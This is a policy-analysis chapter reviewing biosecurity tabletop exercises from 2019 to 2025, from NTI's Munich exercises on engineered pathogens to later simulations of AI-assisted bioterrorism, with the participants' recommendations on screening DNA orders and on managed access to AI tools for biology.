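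## The first Munich exercises on engineered pathogens, 2019 to 2022

The players in Clade X advised an American president, whereas NTI wanted to examine the arrangements between countries. It found an audience at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting in Germany of political leaders, officials and security experts. From 2019 to 2022 NTI ran a biological tabletop every year, in Munich or online. The participants included people who ran or had run parts of the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO) and large health charities. Every scenario involved an engineered pathogen but not AI, which became the subject of the fifth exercise in the series (NTI, 2025).

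The table draws on NTI's own reports and announcements.

| Date and place | Participants | Scenario | Final toll | Organisers' main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019, Munich | 18 | Plague spreads from Vestia, and a terrorist group claims responsibility | No global total, but about 80% of patients die | A permanent UN coordinator, a stronger UN process for investigating attacks, more money for preparedness |
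| February 2020, Munich | 14, plus a keynote speaker | Influenza escapes from a secret weapons laboratory in Aplea | Over 2 billion cases, over 50 million deaths | A new UN mechanism for tracing outbreaks, a body to set norms for risky research, more openness about biodefence |
| 17 March 2021, online | 19 | Terrorists attack Brinia with monkeypox | 3.2 billion cases, 271 million deaths | Graded alerts, the same tracing mechanism, national triggers for action, a biosecurity body, a preparedness fund, sturdier supply chains |
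| 17 February 2022, online | 22 | A state attacks a rival's cattle, and the virus spreads to people | 2.2 billion cases, 120 million deaths | The same tracing mechanism, a UN response unit, protection against hacking, better intelligence |

### Who coordinates and who investigates

NTI ran the 2019 exercise with Georgetown University and the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The scenario involved Vestia, a fictional country with a weak government and an insurgency. Plague had already reached Europe and the United States when Vestia's prime minister asked the UN to investigate a possible attack. According to NTI's *Tabletop Exercise for Senior Global Leaders*, the scenario ended as the UN Security Council called an emergency meeting.

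Cameron and colleagues reported that the participants agreed WHO would lead the medical response but was badly placed to manage the politics and security of an attack. Some wanted the UN to name a permanent coordinator, partly because a standing office might deter attackers. Others preferred to choose a coordinator to suit the crisis, and feared that a new office would confuse agencies that already had their own roles.

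Participants also disagreed about how much priority to give the search for the culprit. Those with a health or humanitarian background generally thought it should come second to saving lives, while those with a security background thought it vital for preventing another attack. Only some participants in 2019 supported the idea of a permanent coordinator, but the organisers recommended one anyway, and NTI made similar proposals after the 2020 and 2022 exercises.

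The 2020 exercise took place just after WHO had declared COVID-19 an international emergency. NTI had designed the scenario in 2019 and rehearsed a version in Washington that December, so its resemblance to COVID-19 was accidental. In the scenario, researchers traced an influenza virus to a state laboratory in Aplea. Aplea's government insisted that the work was defensive, but former employees helped to prove that it was not.

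Nobody has clear authority to investigate an outbreak that merely looks suspicious. WHO investigates natural outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General can send a team when a country alleges a deliberate attack. *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Cameron, Yassif and colleagues, 2020) proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism for such cases, with a roster of experts from many countries who could begin work within 48 hours of UN authorisation. The threshold for sending them would be lower than for the Secretary-General's existing team, but high enough to stop frivolous requests.

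The same report called for an international body to set norms for risky biological research. At Davos in January 2020, before the exercise, NTI and the World Economic Forum had already described a possible new body to reduce biotechnology risks and called for a common global system for screening DNA orders. The exercise brought the idea to influential people who knew little about the problem. Several participants from the private sector were surprised that nobody oversaw DNA synthesis internationally. No government then required DNA makers to screen their orders, a gap that US proposals have since tried to narrow.

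Some participants also looked to nuclear inspections as a model. Countries join the Additional Protocol voluntarily, but once they join they must accept short-notice inspections. A few willing countries joined first, and others then came under pressure to follow. The organisers were more cautious and asked industry and universities to try out voluntary steps such as site visits.

### The 2021 exercise

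By March 2021 the participants had lived through a year of COVID-19. They included Michael Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme; Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief; and George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency. Beth Cameron, the lead author of the two earlier reports, attended as an official of the US National Security Council.

*Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes an exercise that had three moves and a closing roundtable and used news videos to present the scenario.

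| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | Main subject of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2022 | 1,421 | 4 | Assessing the risk and warning other countries |
| 10 January 2023 | 70 million, in 83 countries | 1.3 million | When governments should act, and how to keep supplies moving |
| 10 May 2023 | 480 million | 27 million | Oversight of risky research |
| 1 December 2023 | 3.2 billion | 271 million | Paying for preparedness |

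There was one death for every 355 cases at the first move and one for every 12 by the end. The ratio rose partly because patients die some time after they fall ill, and new cases keep accumulating in the meantime. For this reason, one participant warned that deaths are a poor guide early in a pandemic.

In the scenario, Brinia's government told WHO what it knew and welcomed foreign investigators, which Yassif and colleagues call arguably a "best case", yet no international warning followed. The participants blamed WHO's alert system. WHO could declare an international emergency but had no lesser warning to issue, so officials had a reason to wait until they were sure. All the participants agreed that the system needed significant reform, and they favoured graded warnings like those for hurricanes. Their agreement is notable because it included Ryan, whose own organisation, WHO, would have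 had to change, although no participant was committing WHO to anything.

In the second move, the organisers contrasted two fictional countries. Dranma shut down mass gatherings, required masks and expanded testing early, while Cardus kept its economy open, played down the virus and had far more deaths. The participants concluded that government plans should include "triggers", conditions agreed in advance that start a response before the danger is certain. They accepted that this would cause false alarms.

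Dranma's success is weak evidence for the policy because, as in Clade X, the organisers had scripted the outcome. The participants had better evidence in COVID-19, and one pointed out that countries that acted early had done better. The participants generally opposed closing borders, though they saw value in health checks on travellers. They disagreed about whether to stockpile supplies or to pay manufacturers to keep spare production lines ready.

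At the third move, the participants learned that the outbreak was an attack. A terrorist group in neighbouring Arnica had sympathisers inside Arnica's leading virology institute, which the government supervised poorly, and the attack had gone far beyond what the group intended. The discussion then moved from the response to the source of the danger, which the players in Dark Winter and Clade X had never had to address.

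The participants wanted safeguards at several stages of research. Funders could review a project's risks before paying for it. Some argued that company boards should take responsibility for biosecurity, as they increasingly did for cybersecurity. The participants noted that about 80% of DNA providers belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and so screened their orders. But screening is slow and expensive and needs skilled staff, so companies outside the consortium could undercut those inside it. Several participants wanted a new international body to develop standards, while at least one preferred to strengthen existing institutions.

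Participants in the closing roundtable discussed funding, particularly for countries that cannot afford to prepare. One said that efforts so far had been far too small for the problem.

In NTI's own recommendations, Yassif and colleagues assigned most of the work to WHO, the UN and national governments. They proposed a fund that would raise at least $10 billion a year for ten years and require recipient countries to contribute according to their means. They also proposed a biosecurity body to support screening by DNA companies, standards for research funders, oversight within universities and firms, and checks on scientific papers before publication. The body would work through norms and incentives, so none of these groups would face a legal duty unless governments imposed one.

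Six months after the report came out, countries began to detect real monkeypox cases. The fictional attack was dated 15 May 2022, close to the start of the real outbreak, and social media users seized on the coincidence. NTI published a statement and answers to common questions, much as the organisers of Event 201 had done after COVID-19 appeared.

### A hostile state and hacked databases

The attacker in the 2022 scenario was the government of Manria, which wanted to damage the economy of its rival, Andoriban, by infecting cattle there with a virus. The virus spread to people. Manria then hacked into Andoriban's disease-tracking databases, which hid the source of the outbreak and slowed the response. NTI announced 19 participants at the time but reported 22 in a later summary.

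The participants found that governments neglected intelligence on biological threats and that research and outbreak-response systems were increasingly exposed to cyberattacks. They also found the existing arrangements for assessing outbreaks of unknown origin inadequate. In *Identifying Outbreak Origins*, written for NTI, Korol retells the scenario as it might have gone with a Joint Assessment Mechanism. In her version, analysts notice signs of trouble in Manria early, and inspectors visit the suspect laboratory and discover that it is a weapons facility. Researchers then develop vaccines and treatments sooner.

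Her account does not explain how inspectors would get into the laboratory, which is the hardest step. Manria had attacked a neighbour and falsified its data, so it had little apparent reason to admit them. The participants in 2021 had recognised that an investigation needs the cooperation of the country where an outbreak began. Those in 2020 had discussed how to compel or coax a suspect government to cooperate, but found no sure method. A standing team could still collect samples elsewhere and study the virus's genome, which might be enough to show that an outbreak was suspicious.

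### What became of the proposals

The Joint Assessment Mechanism has apparently remained a proposal. Korol, writing after the 2022 exercise, still calls it "proposed". NTI's *The Joint Assessment Mechanism* (2021) made the full case for it. It was to sit in the UN Secretary-General's office, where it would also continuously monitor biological risks. Yassif and colleagues wanted the UN General Assembly to authorise it by a vote, which would avoid Security Council vetoes.

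The need remains. WHO's 2025 report did not determine the origins of COVID-19. Inter Press Service (2025) reported that, without early samples and full records, a natural origin and a laboratory accident were both still scientifically possible, though most virologists favoured a natural origin. A new mechanism would have needed the same samples and records, so its value would depend on whether it could get them sooner.

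In 2024 WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs health emergencies, to add a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The change took effect in September 2025. WHO accordingly describes its 2020 COVID-19 declaration as the highest alarm available "at the time" in a statement reprinted in DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile*. The amendment gave the participants only part of what they wanted, because the new level sits above the old one and officials still have the same reason to hesitate before the first declaration.

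Funding for preparedness also came, on a smaller scale. In 2022 the World Bank launched the Pandemic Fund to give grants to poorer countries, with initial pledges of about $1.4 billion. NTI deserves little of the credit, because a panel set up by the G20 group of large economies had already called for at least $75 billion over five years, and other campaigners also wanted a fund.

The body for synthesis standards has the clearest link to NTI. It became the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which NTI spun out as a separate organisation in February 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Its head, Piers Millett, took part in the Washington rehearsal of December 2019. IBBIS offers DNA companies free, open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism, and in November 2025 it launched a consortium to develop screening standards.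 It also campaigns for biosecurity rules in the European Union's planned Biotech Act.

NTI had said that either a UN agency or a credible non-governmental institution could create the body, and IBBIS was created by a non-governmental institution. IBBIS can write a standard but cannot make companies follow it. Free software reduces the cost disadvantage that the 2021 participants described, but companies still have to pay people to examine the orders the software flags.

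### AI and software before 2023

NTI's published accounts of these exercises do not describe AI as a danger or make recommendations to its developers. The 2020 report mentions AI only in the job title of a US Energy Department official who attended the rehearsal. Yassif and colleagues wanted UN investigators to use bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, and Korol later added AI to the investigators' tools.

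Software mattered most in the 2022 exercise, as a target for attackers to break into. NTI asked governments, industry and scientists to identify the most serious weaknesses and develop practical solutions. As a result, a laboratory software firm might have had to keep intruders out, but it would not have had to consider how its own customers used the product.

The organisers came closer to a measure aimed at developers when they discussed hardware. Benchtop synthesis machines let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a company that screens orders. In 2020 Cameron and colleagues recommended that policies for selling these machines follow those for fermenters and centrifuges, which also have peaceful and military uses. Such policies would make the seller of a research tool partly responsible for who gets it, and managed access applies the same principle to AI tools for biology.

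Timing explains much of the silence about AI, since the last of these exercises took place nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But AI models that predict protein structures were already famous by 2021, so timing isn't the full explanation. The choice of guests may also have mattered, since the only companies represented at the 2021 exercise were two drug makers, a DNA synthesis firm and a maker of security inks.

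## The first exercises on AI and biological weapons, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but exercise scenarios did not include AI for another year. Between February and May 2023, FP Analytics ran a biological exercise three times, once alongside the Munich Security Conference and twice in Washington. *Battling Biothreats* (2023) describes the scenario, a terrorist attack near the border between Lithuania and Poland that did not involve AI. The report mentions AI only in its background research and in one takeaway, which says that governments, industry and multilateral institutions have a joint role in building resilience against AI's risks. Participants wanted codes of ethics for life scientists, with "clear penalties for non-compliance".

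Biosecurity officials were also learning about AI in other ways that year, including through a White House briefing on chatbots and pathogens and expert workshops with AI companies. In February 2024, FP Analytics returned to Munich with a scenario about an AI-engineered pathogen.

### A pandemic set in December 2025

FP Analytics held the new simulation with CEPI and the Munich Security Conference. In a closed session, twenty-four senior people from security, health and technology worked in pairs, and each pair represented the interests of an assigned role. FP Analytics' *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024) lists thirteen roles. Six were the national governments of Brazil, China, India, Kenya, South Africa and the United States. Five were international bodies: the European Union (EU), WHO, the World Bank, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Africa Centres for Disease Control (Africa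 CDC). The other two were fictional industry groups, one for health and drug companies and one called the Responsible Use of AI Coalition.

None of the earlier exercises had a role for AI developers. This one included an AI coalition, but the report does not name the people who played it. The coalition's proposals are therefore evidence of what informed players expected the industry to argue, not of what any AI company wanted.

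In the first move, a new respiratory disease appeared in Asia, reached Europe and Africa within weeks and killed a fifth of the people it infected. Some scientists suspected genetic engineering. A fictional non-profit, the Global Vaccine Library Consortium, used AI to speed up work on a vaccine, while social media campaigns claimed that AI was dangerous and untrustworthy.

By the second move, set in July 2026, people were getting a safe and effective vaccine and the pandemic was slowing. An anarchist terror group then claimed responsibility for it, and intelligence agencies concluded that the group had used AI tools and stolen from a high-security laboratory. The WHO called a summit to discuss the risks and possible guardrails.

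The table gives each team's main contributions. A blank cell means that FP Analytics reported nothing from that team in particular.

| Team | First move, December 2025 | Second move, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Use of AI Coalition | Worked with WHO to spread reliable information about AI-enabled vaccines | Self-regulation by industry, with guidelines coordinated with public bodies |
| WHO | Worked with the AI coalition on the same campaign | Regulation that prevents harm as well as responding to it |
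| EU | Factories around the world, so that vulnerable communities get doses | Stronger laboratory security, and surveillance and accountability alongside regulation |
| China | Complained of unwarranted distrust of its vaccines during COVID-19 | Treat the virus as a weapon of mass destruction, and add surveillance and accountability to regulation |
| United States | | Stronger laboratory security and a coordinated search for weapons programmes |
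| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | | Started the Secretary-General's procedure for investigating alleged attacks |
| Africa CDC | Regional manufacturing and partnerships to relieve shortages | Objected that poorer countries had suffered from technology they did not develop |
| India | Regional manufacturing and partnerships to relieve shortages | |
| Health and drug companies | Asked governments to plan vaccine distribution with them in advance | |

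FP Analytics did not attribute any individual proposal to the World Bank, Brazil, Kenya or South Africa, but it reported that the teams from the global south generally put supplies first.

### What participants and researchers wanted from AI companies

Only the players in the AI coalition made a specific argument about how to govern AI companies. They said that the technology industry had an obligation to regulate itself because it best understood how people might misuse its products, and that punitive regulation could stifle life-saving innovation. They also wanted closer coordination with the public sector on guardrails for AI in health care and biosecurity.

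Developers' expertise is a good reason to have them test their own models, since they can do so before anyone else has access. It is a weaker argument against penalties, because the company that knows most about a danger may also lose the most money by delaying a product, and a voluntary promise does little to change that.

Other teams were more open to rules. WHO's players wanted regulation that was "proactive and preventive", and the EU and Chinese teams treated regulation as necessary but insufficient. FP Analytics did not record what these rules would require or whether they would bind AI developers, laboratories or DNA companies, so the exchange shows some support for regulation in general but not for any specific duty on developers.

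When the participants stepped out of their roles at the end, they became more specific and described screening DNA orders as an urgent and essential way to reduce the misuse of AI. Like Sandbrink, they reasoned that a digital design is harmless until someone makes it. This is a sound argument for synthesis screening, but it doesn't show that safeguards in the AI model are unnecessary. There is a case for having both if AI-assisted design makes dangerous orders harder to recognise, as Chan and colleagues warned.

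FP Analytics went further than the participants' recorded view and argued for mandatory screening, including rules for benchtop synthesis machines. It noted that a bill before the US Congress would have updated the federal screening guidance but kept it voluntary. The bill would also have commissioned a study of AI threats to health security. FP Analytics expected binding American rules to influence foreign producers as well, because the United States had about 40% of the world market for synthetic biology.

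The passages on the risks of different AI models appear to be FP Analytics' own research, because they attribute nothing to participants. FP Analytics wanted different approaches for chatbots and biological design tools. Citing early studies by OpenAI and RAND, it judged that chatbots gave attackers little they could not already find elsewhere. It considered design tools the more serious long-term risk, but noted that most were unavailable to the public or hard to use.

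If FP Analytics repeated the exercise now, it would have less reason to treat either kind of model as a distant concern. Chan and colleagues review later evidence that chatbots help novices with computer-based tasks and that most of the riskier design tools are open source.

Two of the report's six key takeaways directly concern AI companies. One gives technology firms a leading role in sharing what they know about AI's capabilities, vulnerabilities and pitfalls. The other asks states, multilateral institutions and the private sector to guard against the most likely sources of man-made pandemics, and lists generative AI (models that produce new text, designs or other content) alongside synthetic genetic material and benchtop machines. This second takeaway comes closest to a measure for AI developers, but it doesn't specify what they would have to do. None of the six calls for tests before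 release or limits on who can use a model. Managed access appears only in a proposal for a vaccine library, which would be open to "trusted stakeholders".

### CEPI's influence on the exercise

CEPI, which supported the simulation, leads the 100 Days Mission, an effort to have vaccines and other medical countermeasures ready within 100 days of a new threat. That aim may have influenced what the participants discussed. FP Analytics said it kept control of the research direction and findings.

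*Munich Security Conference* (2024), an announcement the Brown Pandemic Center published beforehand, presented the exercise as "highlighting the ability" of AI to meet pandemic threats and as a way to speed up CEPI's 100 Days Mission. The university centre's leaders advised on the exercise. One of them, Beth Cameron, had led NTI's first Munich exercises. The organisers also wanted to explore misuse, but the announcement described this as misuse of AI "in vaccine design and pandemic preparedness efforts", which fits biological design tools much better than general-purpose chatbots.

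The scenario favoured the same view. The players saw AI help produce a vaccine before learning that it had also helped the attackers. The AI coalition's argument that AI had been crucial to saving lives relied on a success that the organisers had written into the story. The vaccine library also began as part of the plot and ended up in the takeaways as a "promising approach", although FP Analytics did not report any participant asking for one.

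CEPI's mission had less effect on the second half of the discussion. The measure participants called urgent was screening DNA orders, which does nothing to speed up vaccine development. They also discussed laboratory security, the investigation of attacks and the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention.

CEPI's own summary, Hebbeler's *Bringing the 100 Days Mission to the Munich Security Conference*, was narrower. It highlighted the need for partnerships to explore AI's benefits, standards for researchers, and sustained investment. It left out the takeaway on governing AI and synthetic DNA, and did not mention that regulation had come up.

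This fits CEPI's other exercises. CEPI (2022) had already co-hosted *Every Day Counts*, a vaccine exercise for nine officials and nine technical experts, as a side event of the Munich conference. In June 2026 it joined RAND and the Brown Pandemic Center for *The 100 Days Mission Under Pressure* in Malaysia. CEPI's *New models of health-defence collaboration* describes its focus as the defence and health capabilities needed to develop medical countermeasures.

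CEPI does not oppose safeguards on AI tools. *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*, by Cherian and Hebbeler, describes a statement of principles for AI protein design that more than 250 experts supported, and a January 2025 meeting where AI developers and biosecurity experts worked on recommendations. Both concerned the design tools that CEPI's partners use to make vaccines, so CEPI has a practical reason to care how people use them. It has less reason to take on the duties of chatbot companies.

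### The case for faster vaccines

A serious argument for CEPI's priority is that, as Hebbeler pointed out, faster vaccines help whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Governments can therefore invest in them without first settling how much AI helps attackers. Rules for AI developers, by contrast, would do nothing about a virus that spread from animals.

FP Analytics explained how AI could help. Only 26 families of viruses are known to cause human disease. Researchers could use AI to rank them by threat, design prototype vaccines for the most dangerous, and adapt a prototype when a new virus appeared. AI could also find signs of an outbreak in wastewater before tests for people were available. FP Analytics concluded that AI was "necessary" to meet the 100-day target. The examples show that AI could save time at several stages, but they don't show that the target can't be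 met without it.

To show what was at stake, FP Analytics noted that COVID-19 killed at least 5,000 people a day between June 2020 and May 2022. At that rate, 500,000 people would die in 100 days. But vaccination began in December 2020, so vaccines were already in use for roughly three-quarters of those two years. The figure is therefore better evidence of the need to make and distribute enough doses than of the need to invent a vaccine sooner. The participants playing the EU, India and Africa CDC had raised the problem of producing and distributing doses in the first move.

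The scenario also illustrates the limits of a response based on vaccines. The disease reached three continents within weeks, before the vaccine was ready, so prevention would have to rely on other measures. The vaccine took at most about seven months from the outbreak, far less than the 400 days in NTI's later model.

FP Analytics hoped that AI might deter attackers by helping to identify them. It cited a 2018 study that trained an AI model on more than 42,000 engineered DNA sequences from 2,230 laboratories. The model identified the right laboratory 48% of the time, and its top ten guesses included the right one 70% of the time. That accuracy could give investigators leads, but it is weak grounds for an accusation. A secret group with no earlier work in the training data would presumably be harder to find.

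### A simulated advisory body in Trieste

Less than two weeks after the Munich conference, 38 scientists and other experts from 32 countries gathered in Trieste, Italy, to simulate a meeting of a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention. The exercise did not involve a fictional outbreak. The convention, a 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, has no such body, and its member states were discussing whether to create one.

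The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 national academies, organised the meeting with the US National Academies. The Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) says the aim was to test procedures, such as how to choose experts and write a report. The organisers picked AI as the topic because it had attracted so much attention in 2023. An online meeting open to a wider group narrowed the subject that November, and the smaller group in Trieste then examined it in more depth. Participants' name tags left out their countries to remind them that they spoke for themselves.

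After three briefings, the participants split into two groups, discussed how AI might help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security, and listed the benefits and risks. Nobody had to decide what a government or company should do. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, the exercise "did not attempt to formulate recommendations".

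The participants thought that AI-enabled protein design was immediately relevant to the treaty and suggested that a temporary group of specialists study it. They also proposed a basic guide to AI for the treaty's member states. They gave some reasons for caution in judging the threat. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to make a weapon with AI, older biological threats might offer attackers an easier path, and worry about AI could draw attention away from those older threats.

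The discussion of developer measures was brief. One possible future topic was a code of conduct for responsible AI, which would include making tools more transparent. Participants in Trieste noted concerns that too much regulation might harm biosecurity, and that controlled access to AI tools might limit international cooperation. They expected any approach to oversight to lag behind the technology, though the Munich participants had wanted governance to keep pace with it.

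### How a treaty limits what experts can propose

The recommendations are missing mostly because the organisers chose to test a process. Even so, a real advisory body would face limits that a think tank doesn't.

A treaty places obligations on states, so an AI company would acquire a duty only if its government passed a law or made some other binding rule. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chair's text for talks on strengthening the convention, addresses its proposals on science and technology to member states and the convention's small support office. Many of the proposals are voluntary, such as encouraging scientists to adopt codes of conduct. One paragraph concerns national measures to prevent the misuse of biology "arising from emerging and converging technologies". A law on AI developers could fit that description,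 but the paragraph leaves the choice of measures to each state.

Article X of the convention also protects peaceful science by calling for cooperation and the exchange of materials and knowledge, and the working group's mandate is to avoid harming research or economic development. Some states could therefore see managed access to AI tools as a way for rich countries to keep useful technology to themselves, which is close to the concern in Trieste. States already have a similar dispute over biological materials and equipment. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reports that controls on transfers were among the most contested issues at the talks in August 2026.

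Agreement is hard to reach because the talks run by consensus, which in practice lets a single state block a proposal. Negotiations on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001, and states still disagree about how to verify compliance with the ban. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, describes delegates in February 2026 arguing over what the advisory body should write. Some wanted "substantive" reports, which Guthrie took to mean reports with conclusions and recommendations. Others preferred "factual" summaries of the experts' views, and the Trieste report was a summary of this kind.

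A summary that records disagreement can still show governments where the scientific doubts lie, though it gives them no proposal to accept or reject. Speakers at a 2026 meeting held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, said that recording disagreement openly was often more helpful than forcing experts to agree.

The convention already bans biological weapons designed with AI. As Guthrie explains, it prohibits biological agents, whatever technology produced them, unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose and in suitable quantities. But it has no procedure for turning that ban into specific duties for the people who build AI models.

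By the end of the February session, delegates had provisionally agreed on about 75% of the chair's text, and the chair warned that the rest might be the hardest. They made further progress on the advisory body in August. The working group is due to finish its recommendations at a session from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the treaty's review conference in 2027.

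## The 2025 Munich exercise on an AI-engineered virus

In February 2025, a year after FP Analytics' simulation, NTI ran its own exercise about AI at the Munich Security Conference. In the scenario, an extremist group used biological design tools to make a virus that caused a pandemic. NTI's four earlier exercises had mostly been about who should investigate an attack and coordinate the response. This time the organisers asked how to stop people from misusing the tools, and most of the options they offered would have involved the tools' developers. Severance and colleagues published the results that December.

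### Three moves

| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | Deaths as a share of cases | Main subject of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | 1.5% | What biological design tools are, and their lack of safeguards |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | 2.7% | The particular risks and benefits of these tools |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | 7.0% | How to prevent a repeat |

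The scenario begins in Ankovia, a fictional country, where a paralysing disease appears in several cities at once. That pattern looks suspicious, and scientists soon find signs of genetic engineering. The virus has already reached twelve other countries, no vaccine or drug works against it, and some countries are running short of ventilators.

Four weeks later, WHO declares a pandemic emergency, the alert level its member states added in 2024. Investigators trace the attack to KILL-9, a well-funded Ankovian group with several trained microbiologists and virologists. Its members hope to bring about an apocalypse and expect to survive it on a remote, well-stocked compound. They had posed as a biotechnology start-up, and evidence from the compound confirms that they used biological design tools. Meanwhile, researchers are using AI to speed up work on a vaccine.

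The last move was set a year later, as countries started to distribute the vaccine. The participants, now sitting as the commission of inquiry, considered how to prevent the misuse of AI tools for biology. Unlike the players in Dark Winter and Clade X, they never had to ration vaccine or decide whether to close a border.

### Why the fictional toll was so high

The consulting firm Deloitte built the epidemic model. Each patient at first infected an average of 2.4 others, far fewer than in Dark Winter, and after 30 days masks and social distancing cut that number by 40%, to about 1.4. Nine in ten infected people recovered without treatment. The rest became too paralysed to breathe unaided, and the death toll depended on what happened to them.

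The modellers assumed that every severe patient without a ventilator would die, and that 95% of those with one would survive after 28 days on the machine. The appendix gives the number of ventilators in each of WHO's six regions, and together they come to 658,226. Over 400 days, each machine could treat about 14 patients one after another:

658,226 × 400 ÷ 28 ≈ 9.4 million patients

The scenario ended with 857 million infections, which implies up to 86 million severe cases. The world's ventilators could therefore have treated at most about one severe patient in nine. The true share would have been lower, because many machines would have stood idle in the first weeks and hospitals would also have needed them for other illnesses. Ventilators were also distributed unevenly relative to population. The Americas had a third of the ventilators and 13% of the people, while WHO's South-East Asian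 region had 8% of the ventilators and 26% of the people.

The next table applies the modellers' survival rates to all 86 million severe cases. The last row also uses their assumption that one severe patient in ten would go untreated even if machines were available.

| Supply of ventilators | Eventual deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 86 million |
| 658,226, all in constant use for 400 days | 77 million |
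| Enough for everyone who seeks treatment | 12 million |

The scenario's toll of 60 million is below the figure in the middle row, presumably because millions of people had caught the virus too recently to have died. More people would have died even if nobody else had become infected. No country could produce tens of millions of ventilators in a year, but a drug that prevented the paralysis would have reduced the toll by a similar amount.

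The vaccine's arrival date matters as much. The scenario's writers chose day 400 rather than taking it from data. Between the second and third moves, cases doubled about every 33 days on average. At that pace, if the vaccine had arrived 100 days sooner, there would have been roughly 100 million cases by then instead of 857 million. The modellers then assumed that countries would give 4 million doses a day. At that rate, it would take almost five years to vaccinate everyone not yet infected. Severance and colleagues describe the rate as close to the peak during COVID-19, but countries gave about nine billion doses in 2021, or some 25 million a day. The slow rate did not affect the published toll, because the scenario ends as vaccination starts.

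The figure of 60 million therefore reflects assumptions about hospitals and vaccines as much as about AI. Those assumptions also made preventing the attack seem the only good choice, because the medical response in NTI's exercise came so late. In FP Analytics' simulation, by contrast, a fast vaccine made AI appear life-saving.

### How the participants saw the threat

The participants considered the scenario realistic, given the AI tools that existed or that they expected soon. This view was stronger than the evidence in Chan and colleagues' review supports. Several participants argued more modestly that counterterrorism officials worry about such attacks even when they think them unlikely, because the consequences would be great.

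Participants compared KILL-9 with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and with al-Qaeda, both of which had tried to develop biological weapons. Such groups failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities caught them first. Some participants thought large language models in particular might supply some of the missing expertise. Others replied that attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. They broadly agreed that, for now, only technically sophisticated people could make a virus like the one in the scenario.

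The comparison does not quite fit the scenario, because KILL-9 already had the experts that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. In Sandbrink's terms, the scenario involved design tools raising the ceiling of harm, but much of the discussion was about chatbots lowering the barrier for novices.

Participants saw little chance of keeping AI tools from governments that wanted biological weapons, short of changing those governments' aims. One argued that states rarely lack the expertise anyway. Another expected AI to help terrorists mainly with attacks and states mainly with defense, since states could use it for disease surveillance and faster vaccines. That prediction helps explain why the participants concentrated on groups such as KILL-9.

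None of the participants wanted to wait before acting, but they distrusted broad or hasty rules, which they feared would hold back science and create a false sense of security. They preferred to act at the steps an attacker would find hardest to avoid. They suggested monitoring supply chains, payments and digital communications for signs of a weapons programme, and protecting the point at which a digital design becomes a physical object. Governments, banks and suppliers would do most of that work. The participants did not discuss what toolmakers should do until the discussion turned to the design stage.

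### Six courses of action

The organisers offered three technical measures and three forms of governance.

| Course of action | What it would involve | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Toolmakers admit only users who meet set criteria, with stricter checks for riskier tools | The most promising option |
| Incentives | Governments and funders reward good practice with grants, tax breaks or faster regulatory approval | Supported, especially within countries |
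| Built-in screening | Toolmakers add software that refuses or flags dangerous designs | Valued, but not yet mature |
| Codes of conduct | Researchers and toolmakers agree on voluntary standards | Easy to adopt, but possibly "security theater" |
| Punitive measures | Governments prosecute or sanction those who misuse the tools | Sharply divisive |
| Controls on training data | Holders of sensitive pathogen data restrict who can train models on it | The least popular option |

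Participants rated managed access as moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to slow science if toolmakers implemented it well. They wanted scientists to help design the system and researchers in poorer countries to be able to qualify for access. Some thought it could win over academics who favour open sharing, because a good platform would also keep tools maintained and easy to use.

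Some evidence suggests that managed access is feasible. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its tool for predicting protein structures, online, but gives the trained model only to academic and other non-commercial users. NTI cited this example in January 2026, when it turned the Munich option into a framework with four levels of risk. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level. At the highest level, only verified users with a specific project could have a full copy, while verified users with a more general reason could use a version that stayed on the developer's computers. Keeping the model there lets the developer watch for unusual requests and prevents users from removing the safeguards. It also helps scientists who lack powerful computers.

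A simple check of institutional affiliation might not have stopped KILL-9, which had money, real scientists and what appeared to be a company. The closer checks on projects at the highest level would have been more likely to stop it, but only if the developer had put the right tools in that level. Managed access also comes too late for tools that are already open source, as many of the riskier ones are. Small university teams might not have the staff to check users year after year, as NTI acknowledged when it asked funders to help pay for hosting. The participants' rating of "feasible" therefore seems about right for a large company but optimistic for a university laboratory.

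Incentives appealed to participants because they would encourage good behaviour without stifling research. Participants expected grants with biosecurity conditions to work best nationally, because governments have the most influence over institutions within their own borders. The international version would probably meet more resistance. The organisers described a scheme in which only countries that showed a commitment to peaceful research would receive assistance, and states that already complain about controls on biological materials might see this condition as another barrier.

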